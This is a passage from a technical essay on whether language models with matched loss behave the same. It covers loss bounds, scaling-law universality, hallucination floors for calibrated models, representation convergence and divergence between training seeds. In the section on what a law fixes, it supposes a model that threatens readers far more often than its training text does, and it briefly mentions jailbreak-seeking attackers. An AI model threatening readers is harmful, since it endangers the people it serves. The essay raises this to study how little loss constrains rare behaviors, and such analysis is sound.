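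Teney and colleagues turn this into a measure of how underspecified a task is. Among all the models a given architecture can represent, they consider the largest group whose members all have low training and validation loss but almost always disagree with one another on off-distribution inputs. The degree of underspecification is that group's volume as a share of the volume of all the models. If it is above zero, developers can't use scores on ordinary held-out data to identify the model that will do best off-distribution unless they add an assumption about which features matter.

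Researchers trained three networks to answer questions about images. The networks gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, but each relied on different parts of the images.

### Different weights behind the same outputs

Loss depends only on a model's outputs, and different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. In most networks, for instance, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change any prediction. This difference in weights is harmless, but other differences may not be.

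Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, worked out how much a model's outputs determine about its final layer. A typical language model turns a context x into a list of numbers f(x) and stores another list g(y) for every token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so a token is likely when its list points in the same direction as the context's. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under a mild condition one matrix converts the first model's f(x) into the second's for every x, so the two final layers hold the same information in different coordinates. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where the computation can differ even when the outputs are identical.

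If the outputs are only nearly identical, even the final layers can differ completely. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by building a second model from a first. They shuffle the first model's token lists and move its context lists so that every context still points toward the same most likely token. Then they scale up the token lists in both models. As the lists grow, both models give nearly all the probability to the most likely token, so their predictions converge while their context lists stay as different as before. When the length of the token lists rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The correlation between their representations stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 would mean that a matrix converts one into the other.

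This construction needs very confident predictions. Ordinary text is less predictable, so the theorem applies most directly to contexts where only one token is plausible. Nielsen and colleagues add that in language modeling, often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves a model a good deal of freedom in how it treats the others.

Two training runs of the same image classifier reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between the two models' representations was only 0.55. One model placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The example is limited because each model could use only two numbers to represent an image, which crowds the classes together. The divergence between the two models' predictions was also about 1.1 nats, so their outputs differed as well.

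A difference between two models that never affects their outputs has no consequences for users while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and models that produced the same outputs before it may produce different ones afterward.

### What a low loss guarantees

A low enough loss does limit how far apart two models can be. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. Two standard inequalities, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists side by side, tie it to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They are Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality:

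$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}.$$

Pinsker's inequality is the stronger of the two when the divergence is small, but it gives no information once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because the right side is then 1 or more.

Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.02 nats per token. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between its next-token distribution and the true one is on average at most √0.01 = 0.1. (The divergence varies by context, but the square root is concave, so the average distance can't exceed the square root of half the average divergence.) Two models with that excess loss are therefore within 0.2 of each other on average. At an excess loss of 0.5 nats, each model is only guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true distribution on average, so the bound on the distance between the two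 models is 1, which is the largest possible distance and so rules nothing out.

A slightly better limit comes from comparing the two models directly. Let B be the sum over all tokens y of √(Q₁(y)Q₂(y)), which is 1 when the two models agree and shrinks as they separate. If both have excess loss ε, B is at least e^(−ε), and the total variation distance is at most √(1 − B²). Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_1,Q_2) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-2\varepsilon}}.$$

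| Excess loss of both models | Largest average distance from the text (Pinsker) | Largest average distance between the models (Pinsker) | Largest average distance between the models (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 nats | 0.50 | no limit | 0.80 |
| 1.13 nats | 0.75 | no limit | 0.95 |

Nobody can improve the direct limit on how much two models can differ without further assumptions, because two models of a fair coin flip can reach it. When each model's loss is about 0.02 nats above the minimum, one can give heads a probability of 60% and the other 40%. If both always choose the more likely token, they give opposite answers every time.

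The last row of the table is the realistic one, because Qin and colleagues' fit implies about 1.13 nats for a 600-million-parameter model. At that level, two models with equal loss could disagree almost completely. Two models whose losses match to within 0.01 or 0.02 nats can still both be more than a nat above the entropy.

Low excess loss also limits how common large errors can be. Since no term in the sum is negative, the share of tokens mispredicted by d nats or more is at most the excess loss divided by d. At most 0.4% of tokens can be off by 5 nats or more when the excess loss is 0.02 nats, compared with up to 23% when it is 1.13 nats.

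### Why the limits weaken over a whole document

People care about what a model does over a whole answer or document, where small per-token divergences add up. At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token document is 10 nats. At that size, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the model's distribution over documents can differ from the true one.

A single behavior still has a limit. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, set out the principle behind it, called the data-processing inequality: summarizing the data can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. So reduce each document to one yes-or-no question, such as whether it contains an apology. If the answer is yes for a share p of real documents and a share q of the model's, then

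$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; n\varepsilon,$$

where n is the number of tokens and ε is the excess loss per token. Take a behavior found in half of all real documents. With p = 0.5, the left side equals −½ ln(4q(1 − q)). For this to be at most 10, q must be at least about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model with an excess loss of only 0.01 nats could therefore show the behavior in as few as 5 documents in 10 billion.

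This can happen if the behavior depends on one token. Suppose a certain word has a 50% chance of appearing at one particular point in every document, and the behavior follows only if it appears. A model could be perfect on the other 999 tokens and give that word a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its loss on that one token would account for the whole 10 nats.

The left side of the inequality is also the smallest increase in loss from changing how often a behavior occurs. If a model shows a behavior as often as real documents do, changing only that frequency raises its loss over a document by exactly this amount, however high the loss was to begin with. The table gives the increase for documents of 1,000 tokens.

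| Share of real documents with the behavior | Share of the changed model's documents | Added loss per document | Added loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1.6 nats | 0.0016 nats |
| 1 in 2 | 5 in 10 billion | 10 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.10 nats | 0.0001 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.006 nats | 0.000006 nats |
| none | 99.995% | 10 nats | 0.01 nats |

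Each of these changes raises the loss by no more than the usual difference between two training runs with different seeds. Making a rare behavior a hundred times more common raises it by only a hundredth of that difference.

The last row is possible because of which errors the loss penalizes. The loss rises sharply when a model gives low probability to a token that occurs in the text, but very little when it gives some probability to tokens that never occur there. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability at every step to tokens that real text would never have at that point. This adds about 0.01 nats per token to the loss. But if the model generates 1,000 tokens, it will almost certainly produce at least one of these, and about ten on average. Every token after the first one then follows a context that the training text doesn't contain. Developers often discard unlikely tokens during generation,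 which would remove many of these, but they do this after training, so the loss does not reflect it.

### Whether training finds the worst cases

All of these limits are worst cases that allow for every possible model, including ones that no training run would produce. Each run of gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve predictions on the same data, so the runs may well end up with similar models.

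How much a behavior can change also depends on whether the excess loss is spread out or concentrated. If the 0.01 nats are spread evenly over every token, the probability of a behavior that depends on one 50/50 choice can fall to 43% at worst. It can fall to 5 in 10 billion only if the whole document's excess loss is concentrated on that choice.

Some evidence suggests that training tends toward similar models. Teney and colleagues found that different starting weights alone did not always produce very different models, so they had to add a penalty to make the models differ. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of five widths, with 20 seeds for each, to classify points on a plane. The wider networks had more similar predictions and representations, which suggests that larger models may vary less.

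D'Amour and colleagues' mathematical analysis partly supports this reply too. They studied pairs of simple networks that had the same architecture, training data and error but different random weights in the first layer. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, tripled its error and left the other's almost unchanged. Choosing such a shift requires knowing the network's weights. But attackers do search for inputs that break a particular deployed language model, so this case isn't purely theoretical.

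The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because changing the random seed alone produced image classifiers that differed on pixelated photographs. Nobody searched for such classifiers or designed the pixelation to fool a particular copy. D'Amour and colleagues think their method understates the problem, because developers also vary the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size and other choices. However, their experiments used image classifiers, medical models and language models that are small by today's standards, and the variation was large on some tests and slight on others.

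The reply is probably right about behaviors that are common in the training text, because getting their frequency badly wrong raises the loss enough that training will correct it. It is much weaker for behaviors that are rare or absent in the text, because the loss barely depends on how often the model produces them. For those, developers have to test the model itself. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating the result of such a test as a fact about one trained model, and using several seeds before drawing conclusions about an architecture or a training method.

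If many models have the same loss, developers can also choose a better one without increasing the loss. D'Amour and colleagues found a small example in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Some copies relied heavily on the time of day when staff ordered blood tests, which varies between hospitals and has little to do with a patient's kidneys. In a preliminary experiment, they removed the time from the data and retrained the model, and it did just as well on held-out patients.

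## What universal scaling laws could fix about behavior

Ordinary training probably doesn't produce the worst models that a given loss allows, so something must limit which models it produces. Universality in physics is a precedent for this, and fluids are an example.

Heat a liquid in a sealed container, and the liquid and the vapor above it become more alike until, at the critical temperature, the difference between their densities vanishes. For water this happens at about 374 °C, for carbon dioxide at about 31 °C. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference follows a power law:

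$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapor}} \approx B\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_c}\right)^{\beta}.$$

B and T_c differ from fluid to fluid, but the exponent β is about 0.33 for all of them. When water or carbon dioxide gets ten times closer to its critical temperature, the density difference shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 in both. Some magnets have the same exponent, with magnetization in place of the density difference. Near the critical temperature, patches of higher and lower density grow far larger than the molecules, so the shape of the molecules doesn't affect the exponent. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class.

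The exponent β leaves much about a fluid undetermined. For example, water has a liquid phase at 40 °C and carbon dioxide doesn't. This difference depends on the critical temperature T_c, which the universality class doesn't fix.

### The strongest claim for language models

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models form a universality class too. They write the pretraining loss as

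$$L = L_0 + c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3} + c_m\,m^{-1} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-1}.$$

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The width m is how many numbers represent each token inside a layer, and ℓ is the number of layers. L₀ is the loss that remains however large all three become, which Liu and Gore equate with the entropy of the text. They argue that the exponents (one third for time, one for width, one for depth) come from general mechanisms and that only the coefficients c depend on the details.

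The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. In many contexts one next token is nearly certain, and softmax gives it a probability near 1 only when the scores grow very large. As the probability approaches 1, the gradients that drive learning shrink. A term that falls as τ^(−1/3) falls at a rate proportional to its own fourth power, so each time it halves, it falls 16 times more slowly. Each halving takes eight times as much total training.

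The width term comes from interference between features. Models encode far more features of text than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features overlap. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which matches the width exponent. The depth term comes from averaging across layers. Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers make similar, small corrections to the same internal state. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging ℓ of them divides the variance by ℓ. If the layers instead carried out one smooth computation in ever finer steps, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³, which the data don't support.

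To test the formula, Liu and Gore fitted it to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, holding the exponents fixed and adjusting only the coefficients. The time term fits well at every size, and when they let its exponent vary in four of the models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth terms comes from the final losses of only six models, with three unknowns to fit, and they say it is less conclusive.

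The Chinchilla experiments, which DeepMind ran to find the best balance of model size and data, cover more model shapes. Freely fitted to 235 data points reconstructed from that work, the exponents were 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for the number of training tokens, which stands in for time. In a third family, Farseer, the exponent for model size was 0.30 ± 0.01. That is more than three standard errors below one third, so Liu and Gore's description, "broadly consistent", is about right, and claiming an exact match would be too strong. They present the universality class as a hypothesis that needs more work, and Liu is the lead author of all three studies behind it.

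### Why shared exponents do not give equal loss

The coefficients vary much more than the exponents. To compare families, Liu and Gore combine the width and depth terms. A model that grows s times wider and s times deeper has about s³ times as many parameters, N, while both terms shrink by a factor of s. At the best ratio of width to depth, the formula therefore becomes

$$L = L_0 + c_D\,D^{-1/3} + c_N\,N^{-1/3},$$

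where D is the number of training tokens. The last row of the table applies each family's coefficients to a model with 1 billion parameters and 27 billion training tokens.

| | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data coefficient c_D | 2,178 ± 421 | 1,084 ± 11 | 918 ± 6 |
| Size coefficient c_N | 555 ± 46 | 327 ± 4 | 331 ± 3 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21 ± 1 |
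| Excess loss of the example model | 1.28 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.64 nats |

Even if the three families belong to one universality class, a Pythia model has nearly twice the excess loss of a Chinchilla model of the same size and training. Liu and Gore suspect that Pythia's very large batches explain part of this. The 0.05-nat gap between Chinchilla and Farseer is smaller but still several times the usual difference between seeds. However, the families used different text, and another fit to the same Chinchilla data gives 0.73 nats instead of 0.69.

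Two models in the same family can also reach the same loss in different ways. With Chinchilla's coefficients, a model with 8 billion parameters matches the excess loss of the smaller example model after only 8.8 billion tokens. About three quarters of the larger model's excess loss comes from unfinished training, compared with about half of the smaller model's. The formula doesn't imply that the two would make their errors on the same text. Du and colleagues found by measurement that benchmark averages followed loss across model sizes, but the scaling law doesn't entail this.

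Liu and Gore expect new designs to stay in the class. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, should keep the same exponents but have different coefficients. Muon, a newer optimizer, seems to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. A successor model could therefore follow the same scaling law as its predecessor and still differ in every way that depends on the coefficients or the data.

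Most theorists instead think the exponents come from the data. If language contains many features and skills whose frequencies follow a power law, and a model learns the common ones first, then the loss also falls as a power law, with an exponent that depends on how quickly the frequencies drop. One calculation from the statistics of language predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of data. This agrees with early training, but the exponent later in training is steeper, close to one third. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right at different stages, with exponents that depend on the data early on, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. If the exponents depend on the data throughout training, a universal law fixes even less, since changing the data recipe would change the exponents as well as the coefficients.

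### From average loss to a behavior

A law about average loss doesn't describe behavior. To derive a behavior, a theorist needs a condition that training on loss imposes on a model's probabilities, and a property of the text that turns this condition into a prediction about what the model will write. The general limits on common behaviors are derived this way, since a model that gets the frequency of apologies badly wrong has a higher loss, but these limits are loose. A stricter condition can give a more precise result, and the best example concerns hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods.

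The condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) extends the idea to models that write text. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in real text.

They consider statements that no rule can settle, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. Their proof makes the following assumptions:

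- The training documents are independent samples from a distribution that never changes.
- Each document contains at most one such statement, and all the statements in the training data are true.
- Many more false statements are possible than true ones.
- Given the training data, all the statements that don't appear in it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text.

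Suppose that 20% of the training documents state a fact that appears in no other document. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the rest. So the next new document also has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that the collection lacks, which is called the Good-Turing estimate. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training data. The data gives no way to tell which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

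Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$H \;\ge\; M - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

H is the share of the model's statements that are false. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of documents. Mis is the model's miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1, and e^s is the number of false statements for each true one.

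Suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 facts that appear once, and a million possible falsehoods for each truth, with a miscalibration of 0.03 and 99% confidence. Then M is 0.2, the term for falsehoods is 3 × 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 0.0003, and the square root is 0.006. The model must hallucinate on at least 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.006, or about 16%, of the statements of this kind it makes.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, especially the part about equal expected frequencies. Without that part, the third term grows by a factor of n, to 300 in this example, and the bound becomes useless. *Innovation* (2026) also notes that this weaker version gives no information once there are more documents than, roughly, the number of unseen statements available for each true one.

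### What the bound fixes, and what it leaves open

The 2023 proof covers a model that writes freely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For N training examples, with at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least

$$\mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

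where sr is the share of examples whose question appears once with a real answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ is now a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364. If sr is 0.2 and δ is 0.03, the guaranteed error rate is about 15% with 100 million examples, but under 5% with a million, because the third term is then 0.12. The authors' rule of thumb, that a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear once, is the limit for a calibrated model with a very large corpus.

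Kalai and colleagues also show why pretraining makes δ small. Suppose we multiply every answer probability above a certain threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 equals the miscalibration δ, up to sign. If δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss, and training would normally have made that improvement already.

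This links loss to behavior, but it requires only that such a simple adjustment can't lower the model's loss, whatever that loss is. Two models with quite different losses can both be calibrated and so face the same lower limit on hallucination. A model can also match another's loss and be worse calibrated, so equal loss doesn't guarantee that the same limit applies to both.

The bound is also only a minimum, and a calibrated model can hallucinate far more often. For example, a model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple, nearly calibrated algorithm that hallucinates at a rate no higher than M, which proves that the bound can't be raised much in general. The algorithm repeats known facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Real models also make errors that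 this theory doesn't cover, such as arithmetic mistakes and false references to papers that many documents mention.

The theory has some experimental support. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appear once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse, a trade-off the theory predicts.

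The floor may not apply to a finished product. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Post-training can move a chat model in this direction. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and much less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

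Even for base models, the bound constrains the error rate but doesn't fix any particular answer. The proof works because the training data give no evidence about which date is right for a birthday they don't include, so they can't determine which date a model will name either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Two models with the same loss could both invent birthdays for 20% of the people they write about and disagree on the date every time.

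### Do models converge on the same representations?

A stronger form of universality would concern how models represent the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks' representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. If this is right, models with the same loss might have much in common beyond their average error.

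To test it, researchers give two models the same items, such as photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. One measure finds the ten nearest neighbors of each item in each model and counts how many the two models share. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of items. Huh and colleagues reported that models became more alike as they improved. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that similarity correlates strongly with performance on downstream tasks, though researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

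*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the trend is an artifact. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score rises with the width of the models relative to the number of items. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers from two models. Deeper models have more pairs, so the best match improves by chance alone. Width affects neighbor overlap much less. With ten neighbors and 1,000 items, unrelated models share about 1% of neighbors, whatever their width.

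Gröger and colleagues correct the score by shuffling the items, so that photographs no longer match their captions, and recomputing it many times. They count only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend in CKA largely disappeared. Models still shared many of the same near neighbors, but the distances to those neighbors didn't agree. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on a common geometry.

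Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They show that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers, because the level expected by chance grows with the effective dimension of the representations. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, halfway through the language models or at the end, the trend kept its sign. Whether models converge globally is therefore still open.

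The same reply weakens two other results. One rival study found that neighbor overlap falls sharply on larger sets of items. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to keeping the number of neighbors fixed as the set grows, which tests agreement at a finer scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported convergence in minimum spanning trees, which link all the items by the shortest possible set of connections. About 88% of the connections that two models share join an item to its nearest neighbor, so most of that result repeats the neighbor result.

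Architecture may produce some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights, so training had made them less alike. The remaining agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The two numbers are hard to interpret exactly, given what Gröger and colleagues found about CKA, but they show that a high score does not prove models have learned the same thing.

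Even if all good models did have the same near neighbors in their representations, they could behave differently. Two models might both represent a question about picking locks close to questions about locksmithing, yet one might answer it and the other refuse, because the later layers control how a model uses the representation. Shared neighbors would still be useful, since they would make it more likely that models generalize to similar questions in similar ways, but they wouldn't determine which way a model generalizes.

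### Regularity over many seeds

Another possibility is that a law fixes the distribution of outcomes over many training runs but not the outcome of any one run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues this for abilities that seem to appear suddenly. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, its main finding is that near the size at which an ability seems to appear, some runs acquire it and others don't, while the share that do rises smoothly with size.

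Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. The split between successful and unsuccessful runs remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring method didn't create it.

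Training 80 large language models from scratch would cost too much, so one experiment started with Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. This was repeated 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they never learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, its runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored at about the guessing level or better. The larger model reached that level consistently at 10%.

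The distribution of training losses across the runs had a single smooth peak, while their losses on the exam questions fell into separate clusters. A developer who saw only the training loss couldn't have told which runs had learned to answer the questions.

In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. To make a question from "The dog that can bark will sleep", an English speaker moves "will", the verb of the main clause. A simpler rule based on word order would move "can". The question examples in training fit both rules. When the models had six layers and 90% of the other training sentences favored the correct rule, most of the 80 random seeds produced a model that always applied the correct rule, but a few produced one that learned the wrong rule and failed every time.

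If p is the probability that a run acquires an ability, two independent runs differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% of pairs at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.9. One run's result predicts another's only when p is close to 0 or 1. Results from the larger Qwen model suggest that p approaches 1 as models grow, so the abilities most likely to differ between runs are those that a generation of models is only just acquiring.

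This regularity is much weaker than a universal law. Zhao and colleagues show that p changes smoothly in the settings they tested, but they give no formula for p whose exponents carry over to other tasks. Their Qwen runs also shared nearly all their initial weights, so they may vary less than independently trained models, or in different ways. Measuring p is also hard. With 80 runs and p near 0.5, the standard error is still about 6 percentage points, and developers of the largest models usually have only one run.

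### A test for what a law fixes

A universal law determines a property only if the property can't change while the law's conditions hold. We can test this by listing the conditions and looking for two models that meet all of them but differ in the property. Finding one such pair shows that the law doesn't determine the property.

Swapping a calibrated base model's predictions for two people whose birthdays never appear in its training data changes its answers about both people. Its expected hallucination rate, calibration and loss stay the same, because nothing in the data distinguishes one unseen birthday from another. These measures therefore don't determine the particular answers. But under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, there is a floor on the hallucination rate that no calibrated model can get below. A chat model that says "I don't know" more often than the training text does isn't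 a counterexample, because it no longer meets the calibration condition. Its calibration has to be measured before the floor can be applied to it.

If one document in a thousand in the data threatens the reader, a model that does so in one document in ten has a loss that is only about 0.0001 nats per token higher, as calculated earlier. If every model in a family had this fault, L₀ in Liu and Gore's formula would rise by that amount, and the exponents and other coefficients would stay the same. So the scaling law doesn't fix how often a model threatens the reader, even if all of Liu and Gore's claims are right.

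For representations, the test needs a law with stated conditions, and the Platonic hypothesis doesn't yet supply one. Shi and colleagues have begun to develop such laws in small theoretical models. In one model, two learners train with different contrastive objectives, which reward a model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. With enough data, the learners agree on the order of the distances between items, and therefore on which item is nearest, but not on the distances themselves. Only the order passes the test in this model. In trained networks that don't meet the theorems' premises, Shi and colleagues found results that contradicted several of the predictions.

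## Do models with equal loss give the same answers?

The three views differ on individual answers. Those who think loss is enough to predict behavior expect two models with equal loss and the same data recipe to score about the same on a test. Others think many different models can have the same loss, so they expect the two to get different questions right. A scaling law for average loss can't settle whether the two models answer the same questions correctly.

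The cleanest test compares training runs that differ only in their seed, which are usually loss-matched.

### Scores agree better than answers

The best evidence that seeds matter little comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. On the four tests where every size did better than chance, accuracy was similar across seeds. They also trained small classifiers to read parts of speech, names and topics from the models' internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well on every seed and improved at about the same steps in the models' training.

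A run counted as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. The only two outliers both had 410 million parameters, and they were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training. A developer watching the loss would have seen the spikes, so these outliers aren't evidence against using loss to predict accuracy.

The individual answers agreed less well. To compare them, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

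$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, and p_e is the share expected if they chose independently. Agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models all began with the same wrong default answer. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same option on 62.5% of questions.

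Over the same period, each model's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers, which differed between runs.

### Models that improve while moving apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities behind the answers. Using five of the ten seeds at each size, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between pairs of models on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The divergence went through four phases.

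| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; every token gets about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| From 2,000 on | Falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | To continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text |

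The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models moved closer to the true distribution of text while moving further from one another. For example, suppose two models predict the flip of a fair coin, and both give heads a probability of 90%. Each has an excess loss of 0.511 nats, and the divergence between them is zero. If one later gives heads 80% and the other gives it 20%, the excess loss of each falls to 0.223 nats, but the divergence between them rises to 0.83 nats. Models that have learned only word frequencies all make the same errors, but their errors can differ once they start to use context.

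In the last phase, larger models became similar to one another faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. The five 410-million-parameter runs in this comparison include seed 3, one of the two outliers, so the results may understate how similar ordinary runs of that size become.

Agreement also depended on the kind of token. By the end of training, models trained from different seeds made similar predictions on common tokens, function words such as "the" and "of", and tokens that were easy to predict. Their predictions differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions were less alike than before training, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. This fits the argument that rare contexts carry too little weight in the average loss to determine a model's predictions in them.

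### A change of one part in 100,000

Two training runs can diverge even if every seed is the same, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that researchers have seen this kind of divergence in image classifiers and in small or fine-tuned language models.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured how much a tiny difference can grow. They trained a 77-million-parameter model on web text for 5,000 steps. Then they made two copies of a checkpoint from this run, shifted one copy's weights in a random direction by 0.001% of their overall size, and trained both on identical batches.

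After 200 more training steps from step 2,000, the copies disagreed on the most likely token at 35.7% of positions. They gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. When the copies wrote text by always choosing the most likely token, fewer than 1% of the passages were identical. On a sample of 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 answers changed, yet both copies scored 56.0%.

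The same shift at step 4,000 changed none of the 200 answers. Training was sensitive during certain windows, which also appeared with two other seeds but at different steps and with different strength. Sensitivity closely followed the learning rate, which had a correlation of 0.98 across ten checkpoints with how far apart the copies' updates ended up.

The 35.7% figure needs two qualifications. The copies' held-out losses differed by up to 0.06 nats, three to six times the tolerance for loss-matched models, so some of these pairs wouldn't count as matched. Also, a score of 56% on PIQA is barely above chance, since each question has two options. Such a model has little basis for choosing between them, so its answers are easy to change.

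Liu, Xie and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, during 2,000 steps of further pretraining. The copies' losses matched to within 0.0006 nats on average. Their most likely tokens differed at only about 2.3% of positions, and their benchmark answers differed on about 0.2% to 1.5% of questions. Even so, about a third of the passages they generated were different.

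Small differences add up over a long passage. If two models choose different tokens at 1% of steps, and the differences are independent, only about 37% of their 100-token answers will be identical. After the first difference, the models are continuing different texts.

Changes to training can suppress this drift. In one experiment, the researchers slowed the small model's learning during the sensitive windows and made other adjustments to the optimizer. Disagreement on the most likely token fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, and 88.3% of the generated passages were identical. But the validation loss was 0.11 nats higher than with ordinary training, about ten times the usual gap between seeds, so part of the agreement probably came from the model learning less.

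### How flipped answers cancel

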